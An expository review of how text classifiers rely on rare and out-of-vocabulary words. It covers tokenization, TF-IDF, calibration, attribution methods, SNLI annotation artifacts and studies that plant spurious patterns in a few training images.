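# Text classifiers' over-reliance on rare and unknown words, and what explanation methods reveal about it

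## How classifiers handle rare and unknown words, and how their decisions are explained

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. It learns from texts that people have already labelled, largely by associating words with labels. It has many more examples of some words than of others. A thousand training reviews may contain "boring", for instance, while six contain "soporific". Researchers have found classifiers that make high-confidence decisions because of a word that appeared only a few times in the training texts, or not at all. Other researchers have found classifiers that rely mostly on common words, so it is unclear how much rarity itself contributes to the problem.

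A reader who knows that "soporific" means sleep-inducing will call the invented review "The acting is fine but the film is soporific" negative. Without that word, only faint praise is left. A model's classification of the review depends on how often "soporific" occurred in its training data and on how its designers chose to treat words that almost never appear there.

### Why most words are rare

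In most large bodies of text, the n-th most common word occurs roughly 1/n times as often as the most common one, a pattern known as Zipf's law. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. The law predicts about 35,000 for "of" and 23,300 for "and", so the fit is rough. In large corpora, about 40% to 60% of the distinct words occur exactly once.

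The IMDb dataset, a standard collection of film reviews, has 25,000 reviews for training, half of them positive. A teaching notebook, *Working with Text Data*, counts 74,849 distinct words in them, of which only 27,271 occur in five reviews or more. The full vocabulary includes number strings such as "0000000000001", misspellings such as "favorit" and coinages such as "megalunged". The other 47,578 words make up 64% of the vocabulary, but each occurs in only 1.6 reviews on average. If each distinct word is counted once per review, these words account for about 2% of the total, or three per review on average. A classifier therefore has to deal with rare words nearly all the time, even though it seldom sees any particular one.

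Collecting more training text does not stop a model from encountering unknown words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give rough counts of 38,000 distinct words in the million words of the Brown Corpus and 2 million in the 440 million words of COCA, a larger English corpus. The usual formula is V = kN^β, where V is the number of distinct words, N is the length of the text, and k and β are constants that depend on the corpus. β is often around 0.5, in which case quadrupling the text roughly doubles the number of distinct words. New function words such as "of" soon stop appearing, but new names and technical terms keep appearing as the text grows.

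### What three kinds of model do with "soporific"

A linear model gives each word in its vocabulary a column. To classify a review, it multiplies the value in each word's column by a coefficient learned in training and adds up the results. The value is often the word's TF-IDF, which is its count in the text (term frequency) times a weight that is larger for words found in fewer documents (inverse document frequency, or IDF). For a word that occurs once in a review, the formula in *Working with Text Data* comes to log((N + 1)/(n + 1)) + 1, where N is the number of training reviews and n is the number that contain the word. With 25,000 training reviews, the value is 1.69 for a word that occurs in half of them and 9.18 for a word that occurs in six.

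Suppose that "soporific" is in six training reviews and has a coefficient of 0.4 towards the negative label, that "fine" is in 1,250 reviews and has a coefficient of −0.2, and that the other words in the sentence have coefficients of zero. Lopardo and Garreau (2022) note in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* that a word's contribution in a model like this one is exactly its coefficient times its TF-IDF value. So "soporific" contributes 3.67 and "fine" −0.80, for a total of 2.87. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^−t) turns that total into a probability of 0.95 for "negative". If "soporific" were in half of all reviews and had the same coefficient, its lower IDF weight would reduce its contribution to 0.68. The total would then be just below zero, and the label would flip to positive.

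Whether a TF-IDF model over-relies on rare words depends on the data and on how strongly training penalises large coefficients. Training usually includes such a penalty, but it restricts rare words less because their high TF-IDF values let a small coefficient have a large effect on the prediction. On the other hand, only six of the 25,000 reviews can move the coefficient of "soporific" away from zero during training. A high TF-IDF value also doesn't indicate sentiment. The notebook's list of IMDb words with the highest values in any single review includes "homer", "dillinger", "zizek" and "titanic", mostly names that a reviewer would repeat. "The" is also on the list, presumably because of a very long review, while "poignant" and "stinker" rank near the bottom.

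The notebook also reports that a logistic regression on plain word counts reached a cross-validated accuracy of 0.89 both with all 74,849 words and without those found in fewer than five reviews. Rare words therefore added almost nothing to that model's average accuracy. However, an average can hide many reviews whose predicted labels changed in both directions, and this section is concerned with those reviews.

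If "soporific" never occurred in training, a linear model has no weight for it and ignores it. A nine-word review has few other words to indicate its sentiment, so the probability of "negative" falls to 0.31 and the model classifies the review as positive. *Word Vector Enrichment of Low Frequency Words in the Bag-of-Words Model* (2017) lists rare and out-of-vocabulary words among the weaknesses of word-count models that hurt most on short texts.

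Neural classifiers of the 2010s represented each word by an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers. An LSTM processes the vectors one at a time, updating an internal state at each step. A convolutional network (CNN) applies filters to short windows of neighbouring words. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, built a CNN on vectors pretrained on 100 billion words of Google News. In SST-2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, 14,838 of the 16,185 distinct words had a pretrained vector, and the other 1,347 started with random ones.

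Fine-tuning can make a random vector useful if the word occurs often enough. In Kim's experiment, the exclamation mark had no pretrained vector. While its vector stayed random, its nearest neighbours included "entire" and "changer"; after training they were "lush", "beautiful" and "terrific". But exclamation marks are common in film reviews. A word that occurs only twice provides very little training signal, so its vector may well stay close to its random starting value.

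Kim's design also shows how one word can dominate a whole text. Each of the network's 300 filters computes a value for every window of three, four or five words, and passes on only the highest. If the window around "soporific" produces the highest value for some filter, nothing elsewhere in the review can lower that filter's output. The same is true of common words.

Many word-level models don't give rare words their own vectors. Their designers set a cut-off, often five occurrences, and replace every word below it with one shared "unknown" token, UNK. A word missing from the vocabulary is called out-of-vocabulary (OOV). If "soporific" falls below the cut-off, the model receives "the acting is fine but the film is UNK". It would receive the same text if the last word were "megalunged" or a misspelt "brilliant". UNK itself is common. *Bayesian Compression for Natural Language Processing* (2018)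 lists the words that a heavily pruned IMDb model retained, in order of frequency, and the OOV token comes second, after the start marker and ahead of "and" and "to". Its vector therefore gets plenty of training. If the thousands of words that UNK replaces appear slightly more often with one label, the model learns to treat every new unknown word as slight evidence for that label. It can therefore over-rely on UNK, though not on any individual word that UNK replaces.

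Pretrained transformers, from BERT in 2018 to today's large language models, mostly avoid UNK by splitting words into pieces. The usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a corpus into a new token, and repeats tens of thousands of times. Jurafsky and Martin work through it on a toy corpus, "set new new renew reset renew". The pair "n" and "e" occurs four times and becomes "ne", then "ne" and "w" become "new", and a few merges later "re" at the start of a word becomes a token. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. It can build "lower" from "low" and "er" even if "lower" never appeared in the corpus. In practice, vocabularies have 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, so common English words are single tokens and rarer ones are split into pieces. Versions that start from bytes instead of characters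 need no unknown token, because the vocabulary can include all 256 possible bytes.

A tokenizer might split "soporific" into "sop", "or" and "ific". Each piece also occurs in other words, so each has its own frequency in the training data. The whole word can be common in pretraining but rare in fine-tuning. It may have occurred thousands of times when the model was learning to predict general text, but only six times when it was learning to label reviews. Claims about "rare words" in transformers are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which data the count comes from.

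Splitting words into subwords still leaves rare tokens. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained language models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on IMDb text with a vocabulary of 32,005 subword tokens. Most of those tokens were still infrequent, and the models learned them more slowly than the frequent ones. The gap widened with weight decay, a common training setting that pulls parameters towards zero. In one set of runs, raising weight decay from 0 to 1 increased the ordinary training loss from 0.051 to 0.068, and the loss with every distinct token weighted equally from 0.066 to 0.163. These models were predicting the next token rather than labelling reviews, so the result shows only that they learned rare tokens poorly, which could lead a classifier either to ignore those tokens or to over-rely on them.

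However, a fine-tuned classifier could find rarer words easy to rely on, because they are easier to identify from their embeddings. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) tested how well a simple classifier can identify a word from its embedding. The classifier was wrong for 42% of words with more than 10 million occurrences in the training data, but for only 3% of words with 100 to 1,000. Very common words tend to have many senses, and their embeddings are more spread out. The experiment did not test whether fine-tuned classifiers do rely on rarer words.

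### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to the label it predicts, which is 0.95 for the review above. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and the curve for a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal.

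The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model labels 100 reviews. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 and it gets 51 right, an accuracy of 0.85. For the other 40, its average confidence is 0.65 and it gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

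Suppose that five of the 60 confident predictions depended on a rare word, and that only one of the five was correct. Confidence then exceeds accuracy by 0.75 for these five reviews, but by only 0.04 for the other 55, of which 50 were classified correctly. The ECE is still 0.06. A model can therefore seem reasonably well calibrated overall while being highly overconfident when it relies on rare words. Detecting this requires measuring calibration separately for those texts.

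*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which did much to popularize ECE, found that miscalibration had been getting worse even as networks made fewer errors. However, *VOLTA* (2026) cites findings from 2021 that some newer image models are both highly accurate and well calibrated. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Because of problems like these, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) checks its findings against other measures, including the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probability and the outcome. The Brier score counts each prediction separately, and a wrong label at 0.95 confidence gets a penalty of about 0.90 out of a possible 1.

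### How explanation methods score a word

Researchers use explanation methods to find which words were responsible for a prediction, since confidence alone does not identify them. Most of these methods give each token a score, called an attribution or salience, that is supposed to measure how much the token contributed to the prediction. The linear model above is convenient for testing them because the correct scores are known: 3.67 for "soporific" and −0.80 for "fine".

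Leave-one-out, the most direct method, deletes a token, runs the model again, and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. Deleting "soporific" lowers it from 0.95 to 0.31, a score of 0.64. Deleting "fine" raises it slightly, to 0.98, so "fine" scores −0.03. The method struggles with redundant words. If the review had ended "soporific and tedious", deleting either adjective alone might have changed the probability little, and both would have scored low. Some versions replace the token with UNK or a mask token instead of deleting it. In either case, the resulting sentence may be of a kind that was absent from the training data.

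Computing the gradient norm requires access to the model's internals. The gradient gᵢ of the model's output f with respect to xᵢ, the vector of the i-th token, measures how fast the output changes as that vector changes. The score is the length of the gradient, ‖gᵢ‖. A length is never negative, so the score cannot distinguish a word that is evidence for the label from one that is evidence against it. The score also leaves out the size of the input. In the linear model, the gradient is the coefficient, so "soporific" scores twice as high as "fine" (0.4 against 0.2), although its contribution is 4.6 times as large.

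Gradient times input includes the missing input term by taking the dot product gᵢ · xᵢ. For the linear model, this gives exactly 3.67 and −0.80. In a neural network it is only a local approximation, and it can fail when the output has levelled off. If a review contains overwhelming evidence for one label, a small change to any word barely changes the output, so the gradients are close to zero even for the words that supplied the evidence.

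Integrated gradients deals with this levelling off by looking at more than one point. It starts from a baseline b that stands for missing information, often a zero vector or a row of UNK or mask tokens, and moves from there to the real text in m equal steps. It averages the gradients along the way and computes

score of token i = (average gradient for token i) · (xᵢ − bᵢ)

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, use 100 or 1,000 steps. With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. If "soporific" has already become UNK and the baseline is also UNK, then xᵢ − bᵢ is zero and so is the score, however much UNK affects the prediction. Leave-one-out also gives UNK a score of zero when it replaces tokens with UNK, but it can detect UNK's effect when it deletes them.

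LIME needs only the model's outputs. In the version that Lopardo and Garreau describe, it makes 1,000 altered copies of the text. For each copy, it picks a random number of distinct words and deletes every occurrence of each. In the example, which has nine words but only seven distinct ones, removing "is" deletes both occurrences. LIME then runs the model on all the copies, weights each copy, and fits a small linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present. Its coefficients are the word scores. Other versions mask words instead of deleting them, which reintroduces the problem with UNK.

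Anchors does not score individual words but returns a small set of them, called an anchor, that is enough to keep the prediction the same. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) defines an anchor's precision as the probability that the label stays the same when the anchor's words are kept and each other word has a 50% chance of being replaced with UNK. Coverage is the share of documents in the corpus that contain the anchor. In the paper's example, a restaurant review praises the menu and the food, and calls the service "not bad" and the prices "fine". Its anchor is "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

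Ideally, Anchors would find the set of words with the greatest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. Coverage takes a lot of computation to measure, so the standard software looks for the shortest set instead, assuming that shorter anchors tend to apply to more texts. That assumption fails for rare words. In the linear example, {"soporific"} has a precision of 1, because no combination of the other words changes the label when it is present, while {"fine"} has a precision of only 0.5. The shortest anchor is therefore "soporific" alone, which has a coverage of six reviews in 25,000, or 0.024%. It correctly explains this prediction but applies to almost no other film reviews.

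The methods measure different things, and on a real network they can give very different results. Bastings and colleagues show four of them ranking the word "eastwood" anywhere from most to least important in the same sentence. The standard for choosing among them is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how right an explanation looks to a reader. A highlight on "soporific" looks right to any reader who knows the word, even if the model based its prediction on "acting". Checking faithfulness requires knowing independently which words the model used, which is simple for a linear model and very hard for a transformer. Researchers have tried human judgements, gradients and changes in predicted probability as substitutes for that knowledge, and have ended up recommending different methods.

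### The question for the cases

A model can have good reason to rely on a rare word, as when it correctly labels a review negative because the review contains "soporific". Reliance becomes a problem when the model gives the word more weight than it deserves as evidence. This would happen if all six training reviews containing "lighthouse" happened to be negative and the model treated the word as a sign of a negative review. That would be a shortcut, which Bastings and colleagues define as a decision rule that a model learned from its training data and that is not expected to hold once the data shift slightly.

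Many shortcuts don't depend on rare words, and some involve very common ones such as "not", "out" and "10". Bastings and colleagues mention BERT classifiers trained on IMDb that largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Other models relied too much on negation when judging whether two sentences contradict each other, or on words for identity groups when judging whether a comment is toxic.

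Low training frequency may itself make a model over-rely on a word, or it may be one factor among several, because rare words also differ from common ones in other ways. Many are names or belong to a single topic. They have fewer senses, tokenizers split them into more pieces, and TF-IDF gives them larger weights before training starts. Any of these differences could produce a confident mistake that looks like an effect of rarity. The strongest evidence would come from comparing words that predict a label equally well in the training data but occur at different frequencies, and checking independently that the model was using them.

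## Words seen a few times in training: chance links to a label

A word that appears in only a few training texts can look like strong evidence for a label by chance. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from 2015, is useful for studying this because no single word should give the answer away. Each of its roughly 550,000 training items is a pair of sentences, and the classifier has to decide how the second relates to the first. Crowd workers saw a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three sentences (the hypotheses), one that had to be true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that had to be false (contradiction). *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) gives the example of a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness. The worker's entailed sentence puts them outdoors, and the contradiction puts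 them in a living room.

Classifiers that see only the hypothesis do much better than guessing, though the hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69% accuracy from one, against 34% for always choosing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67% from a simpler model based on words and word pairs. Most of this advantage comes from the workers' habits. An easy way to contradict a caption is to write that the person is asleep, or that nobody is there. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, count 2,381 training pairs that contain "nobody", of which 2,368 are contradictions.

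Chance links are harder to find than annotators' habits. Those habits shaped both SNLI's training set and its test set, so a model that exploits them scores well on the test set. A chance link recurs in new data only by luck, so relying on it doesn't improve test accuracy on average. High scores for hypothesis-only models are therefore evidence of habits, but almost no evidence of chance links.

### How often chance produces a perfect clue

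If a word is unrelated to two equally common labels, all n of its occurrences fall under the same label with probability 2^(1−n), because each occurrence after the first has a 1 in 2 chance of matching the first. This probability is 100% for one occurrence, 25% for three and 6% for five. With three labels, as in SNLI, it is 3^(1−n), or 100%, 11% and 1.2% for the same counts.

Even if none of the 47,578 rarest words in the IMDb film reviews had anything to do with sentiment, at least 30,000 of them would, by chance, occur only in positive reviews or only in negative ones.

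SNLI pairs each caption with one hypothesis for each of its three labels, so even a word found in a single caption occurs about equally often with every label. Words in the hypotheses aren't balanced this way, so a rare one can be linked to a label by chance.

Two published word lists suggest that many of these links weaken as more data come in. Poliak and colleagues listed the ten words most closely tied to entailment, among words with at least five occurrences. "Opposing" was on the list with all five of its occurrences under entailment, and "instrument" with 90% of 20. Their counts seem to come from one of SNLI's smaller splits, since "Nobody" occurs only 52 times in them. Proebsting and Poliak made a similar list from a much larger sample of SNLI's training pairs. It contains the most frequent words with at least 80% of their occurrences under entailment, down to a word with only ten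 occurrences. Only three of the earlier ten words, "Humans", "least" and "activity", are on it. Those three are 7 to 16 times as frequent in the larger sample, so the other seven probably had enough occurrences to qualify too, and most of them must have dropped below 80%.

### What training does with the clue

In a logistic regression on word counts, every training text that contains a word pushes the word's coefficient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives to the correct label. If all the texts with that word have the same label, they all push in the same direction. The pushes shrink as p rises, but p never reaches 1, so without a penalty on large coefficients, the coefficient keeps growing for as long as training continues. This happens even if the word occurs only once.

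A penalty stops this growth, and it stops it earlier for rarer words. Suppose that there are two labels, that the other words in the texts contribute nothing, and that training minimises

n · log(1 + e^(−w)) + w²/2

where w is the word's coefficient and n is the number of texts that contain it, all with the same label. The coefficient settles at 0.40 for one text, 0.88 for three and 3.36 for 100. On its own, the word then produces a confidence of 60%, 71% or 97%. This is sensible behaviour: the model trusts the word more as the evidence accumulates.

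TF-IDF weighting can undo the penalty's restraint on rare words. With 25,000 training texts, a word found in only one of them has a TF-IDF value of 10.4. Under the same penalty, the word's contribution is 3.43, which gives 97% confidence based on a single text. Many implementations weaken this effect by rescaling each text's values to a length of one. In real texts, the other words also explain part of the label, leaving less for the rare word to explain.

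Neural models have the opposite tendency, because a rare word's vector gets few updates and stays close to its initial value. In three passes through SNLI, "nobody" gets about 7,000 updates, while a word that occurs once gets three.

But a word with a poorly trained vector can still mislead a classifier. The layers above the vector learn from every text, and they can learn to respond to the vector as it is, whether its starting values were random or pretrained. A pretrained model may also have a good vector for a word that is rare only in the fine-tuning data. Whether a rare word misleads the classifier depends on the model and on how long it trains. Experiments that plant patterns in a handful of training texts test this more directly.

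### A test that rare words cannot fail

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) make the strong assumption that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label. That is, p(y | xᵢ) should be the same for every label y, where xᵢ stands for the presence of word i. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. The assumption applies even to "amazing" in a film review. The word goes with positive reviews, but competent readers know that it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and they don't decide from that word alone.

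Real datasets break the rule, and Gardner and colleagues describe how with a model called rejection sampling. Imagine a writer who draws examples from an unbiased source with two labels. Whenever an example contains word i and has label 0, the writer throws it away with probability rᵢ and draws again. For every example with the word and label 1, there will then be on average 1 − rᵢ with the word and label 0. The share with label 1 is therefore

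p(y = 1 | xᵢ) = 1 / (2 − rᵢ)

This is one half with no rejection, two-thirds if the writer rejects half of the unwanted examples, and 1 if the writer rejects all of them. The process is meant to produce results similar to people's writing, not to describe how people actually write.

More data from the same writers will not remove such a bias, because the share converges to 1/(2 − rᵢ). A larger dataset only makes smaller biases detectable. Consistent with this, a random 24% sample of SNLI contained far fewer detectable links than the full dataset. Chance links, by contrast, disappear for any particular word as the data grows, but the added data also brings new rare words with new chance links.

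To detect biased words, Gardner and colleagues compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences under a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 for SNLI. A large z means that chance is an unlikely explanation. They set the significance level at 0.01, but SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, and at that level around 280 harmless words would fail the test by luck. So they divide 0.01 by 28,000, a standard precaution called the Bonferroni correction. A word then needs a z of about 4.96 to be flagged.

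For a word that always occurs under the same label, p̂ is 1 and the formula reduces to z = √(2n). Twelve occurrences give 4.90 and thirteen give 5.10, so the word needs at least thirteen to be flagged. The formula relies on an approximation that is rough for such small counts. An exact binomial test, which requires (1/3)ⁿ to be below 0.01/28,000, puts the minimum at fourteen. Rarer words can never be flagged, even if they always occur under one label. A word with a weaker link needs far more occurrences, about 200 if half of them are under one label.

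This is reasonable for a test of whether the people who wrote a dataset had biased habits, since three occurrences of a word are no evidence of a habit. But it doesn't show that a model will ignore the words that pass. The logistic regression above starts raising a word's coefficient after one occurrence, without a significance test. Later uses of the test have sometimes excluded even more rare words. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a dataset of commonsense statements and left out all words with fewer than 20 occurrences as not statistically significant, although by the same formula a word found only in plausible statements could have been flagged after six occurrences.

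Earlier researchers had ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, y) = log [ p(w, y) / (p(w) · p(y)) ] = log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

A word that occurs once in SNLI has a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of log 3, or 1.10, with its label. That is the highest possible value, slightly above the 1.09 for "nobody" and contradiction, so a plain PMI ranking starts with thousands of words that occur only once. Gururangan and colleagues avoided this by adding 100 to the raw counts. If every combination of word and label gets the extra 100, the PMI of a word that occurs once falls to 0.01, while that of "nobody" falls only to 1.02. However, this also hides rare words.

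Gardner and colleagues then checked whether models learn the links that their test detects. They tested ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on RTE, an entailment dataset about a hundredth of the size. They grouped words by the label with which each had its highest z, and for each label compared the 50 words with the highest z against the 50 with the lowest. They gave the models one word at a time, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. On SNLI, the average probability of the label was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, the difference was 2.2 points for entailment.

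The researchers acknowledge that a single word is a very unnatural input, and a model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence. The experiment also included only words with at least 20 occurrences, and the highest z values often belonged to very common words, such as "for" and "to", which topped the list for the neutral label. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models learn weak links between frequent words and labels, but it does not show how they treat a word that occurs three times.

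### The opposing finding: models prefer frequent words

In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, another study from the same year, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) concluded that classifiers concentrate on frequent words and learn rare ones poorly. They fine-tuned BERT on two datasets, MNLI and FEVER. MNLI is a successor to SNLI with 392,702 training pairs from more varied sources. FEVER has 242,911 training pairs of a claim and a piece of evidence, and the model must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

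They ranked the words in each dataset by local mutual information (LMI), which is PMI multiplied by how often the word and the label occur together:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

The table compares the three measures for a dataset with three equally common labels. It gives LMI with the count in place of the probability p(w, y), which keeps the numbers readable and doesn't affect the ranking. The last row is an invented example of a common word with a weak link to a label.

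| Occurrences under one label | PMI | z | LMI (count × PMI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.10 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.10 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 13 of 13 | 1.10 | 5.1 | 14 |
| 2,368 of 2,381 ("nobody") | 1.09 | 68 | 2,589 |
| 4,000 of 10,000 | 0.18 | 14 | 729 |

A few words have a very high LMI and most have almost none, so the ranking has a short head and a long tail. Du and colleagues defined the head as the top 5% of words for each label. It consisted largely of function words, negations, numbers and punctuation, which they considered mostly uninformative for the task. They considered the tail more informative.

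The researchers then used integrated gradients, with 50 steps and a baseline of zeros, to score every word in every training text. On MNLI, the highest-scoring word belonged to the head of the distribution in 25.3% of texts. At least one of the top two did in 51.3%, and at least one of the top three in 66.0%. The corresponding figures for FEVER were 10.8%, 26.9% and 31.4%. The highest-scoring word was also nearly always in the sentence that crowd workers had written, which fits the idea that the model exploited their habits. They concluded that the models rely heavily on the head and usually ignore the tail.

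The percentages are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they look. The most frequent 5% of distinct words make up much more than 5% of running text. In the Brown Corpus, "the", "of" and "and" alone account for about 13.5% of all words. A word picked at random from an MNLI pair might well belong to the head 25% of the time, and the study reports no such baseline. The ratios also imply that second-ranked words belonged to the head more often than top-ranked ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the models leaned mainly on the head. On MNLI, the second word was in the head and the first was not in 26.0% of texts (51.3 minus 25.3), compared with 25.3% where the first word was in the head. On FEVER the gap is wider, at 16.1% against 10.8%.

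The study's design probably couldn't have detected reliance on rare words. LMI is proportional to frequency, so a word that occurs three times can't reach the head even if it always appears with the same label. When such a word got the highest score in a text, the study counted it among the 74.7% outside the head, together with ordinary nouns and verbs that occur hundreds of times. To separate the two, the study would have had to record the training frequency of each top-scoring word and compare it with the frequencies of the other words in the same text.

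Another problem is that Du and colleagues computed integrated gradients only through a bidirectional LSTM they had placed on top of BERT. The LSTM's inputs are BERT's output vectors, one per token, and BERT has already mixed information from the whole text into each of them. If a rare word affected the decision, some of its influence could have reached the LSTM through the vector for "not" or for a full stop, and the method would have attributed that influence to that token.

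The study also reports that models learn shortcuts first and the tail of the distribution later. The researchers split MNLI's training set into "shortcut" and "hard" halves and trained on one half and then the other. Validation accuracy rose quickly during training on the shortcut half and fell during training on the hard half. But they measured how prone a text was to shortcuts partly by whether the model's explanation for it after the first pass resembled the final one, so texts whose explanations settled early were already more likely to be counted as shortcut texts.

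The remedy they tried gives better evidence that frequent words matter. They retrained BERT with less confident target probabilities for texts with high shortcut scores. Accuracy on MNLI's "hard" test set, made up of pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, rose from 75.4% to 77.1%. With scores based only on whether a top-scoring word was in the head of the distribution, it still reached 76.6%. With the scores shuffled at random among the texts, it fell to 73.7%. So words in the head do seem to identify texts from which BERT learns shortcuts. The same model could still make occasional confident mistakes because of rare words, since each rare word affects too few texts to change an average much.

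### Which links are harmful?

Gardner and colleagues treat every link between a single word and a label as spurious, and two replies from 2022 dispute how useful that is. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates two properties that their definition conflates: whether a word predicts the label in the data, and whether changing the word would change the label.

Eisenstein gives the example of restaurant comments that usually praise pizza and criticize sushi. If three-quarters of the comments about pizza are positive, "pizza" predicts the label, yet replacing it with "sushi" in a given sentence doesn't change the sentiment. Replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" does. A word can also affect the sentiment without predicting the label. If writers negated exactly half of their positive and half of their negative sentences, "delicious" would not predict the label on average,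 although it would still affect the meaning of every sentence it was in. Eisenstein concludes that telling a harmful link from a legitimate one requires knowledge of the subject.

This is especially true of rare words. If "soporific" and "lighthouse" each occur in six reviews, all negative, they have the same PMI, z and LMI, and no calculation on these counts can distinguish them. A pretrained model might distinguish them if it has learned from other text what "soporific" means, but a model trained from scratch on the reviews has no basis for doing so.

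*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) accepts the competency argument and extends it. In its toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once under each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still classify all four phrases correctly by memorising pairs of words, but it will then misjudge "not very good". If the pairs were balanced too, a model could memorise longer combinations instead. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn.

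In the toy dataset, each pair of words occurs exactly once, so each is perfectly linked to a label by chance. The same happens on a larger scale in real data. Most word combinations are much rarer than the words in them, so a dataset with few rare words can still contain many rare phrases.

Serrano and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to balance SNLI. They weighted the training pairs so that 3,866 words, each occurring at least 100 times, would be spread more evenly across the three labels. The average imbalance of these words fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but among 200 randomly chosen word pairs it rose from 0.059 to 0.122. RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted data were still more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label than when it didn't, and so was an LSTM trained from scratch.

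The counts for "nobody" help explain why. To balance the labels perfectly, the 13 pairs that aren't contradictions would need two-thirds of the word's total weight, so each would count about 360 times as much as one of the 2,368 contradictions. Every other word and phrase in those 13 pairs would gain weight too. The researchers point to the lack of variety in such small groups. A model learns less from a few heavily weighted examples than from many different ones, and it may still recognise the usual combination of word and label better.

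More recent work on SNLI also found label clues in frequent words. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the original instructions for crowd workers and had each model write its own hypotheses. A BERT classifier given only these hypotheses was right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. In GPT-4's version, "swimming" occurs 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions, because the model kept placing people in swimming pools. The top contradiction word in the human-written sample, "sleeping", occurs 1,747 times. A simple classifier using ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on every machine-written version but barely beat guessing on the human-written data. Training data written by language models may therefore link common words to labels more strongly. The lists of give-away words include only the ten most frequent per label, so they can't show whether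 chance links between rare words and labels became more or less common.

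## Patterns planted in a handful of training examples

Word counts can show that the training data contains a false clue, but not how many examples a model needs before it starts to use that clue. To measure this, researchers plant a clue in a known number of training examples, train a model, and then add the clue to unrelated test examples. The most careful studies of clues planted in only a few examples used image classifiers.

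### One to three images among 50,000

*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) cites a face-recognition model whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The model then gave other pictures with pink backgrounds a higher probability of showing Blair. To reproduce this kind of mistake under controlled conditions, Yang and colleagues used MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (60,000 of clothing) and CIFAR10 (50,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles). In each dataset they chose a target class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100 or more of its training images, keeping the correct labels.

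They tried seven patterns. Three were small marks, three were random noise spread over the whole image at increasing strengths, and one resembled the digit one. To measure whether a network had linked a pattern to the target class, they computed a spurious score, the share of test images x for which

f(x with the pattern) − f(x) > ε

where f is the predicted probability of the target class and ε is 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for these datasets. If the pattern raises the probability of "zero" from 0.02 to 0.15 in 300 of 1,000 test images and barely changes it in the rest, the spurious score is 0.3.

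With the strongest noise pattern, three planted images raised the score significantly on all three datasets, and in some cases one was enough. Small marks required more images. Even with the strongest mark, only the simplest type of network learned the link from fewer than 100 images. A convolutional network needed somewhat more, and deeper networks hardly learned it at all, although the researchers tested those on a different dataset. Across the seven patterns, the average score was higher for patterns that changed the image more (correlations of 0.84 to 0.98).

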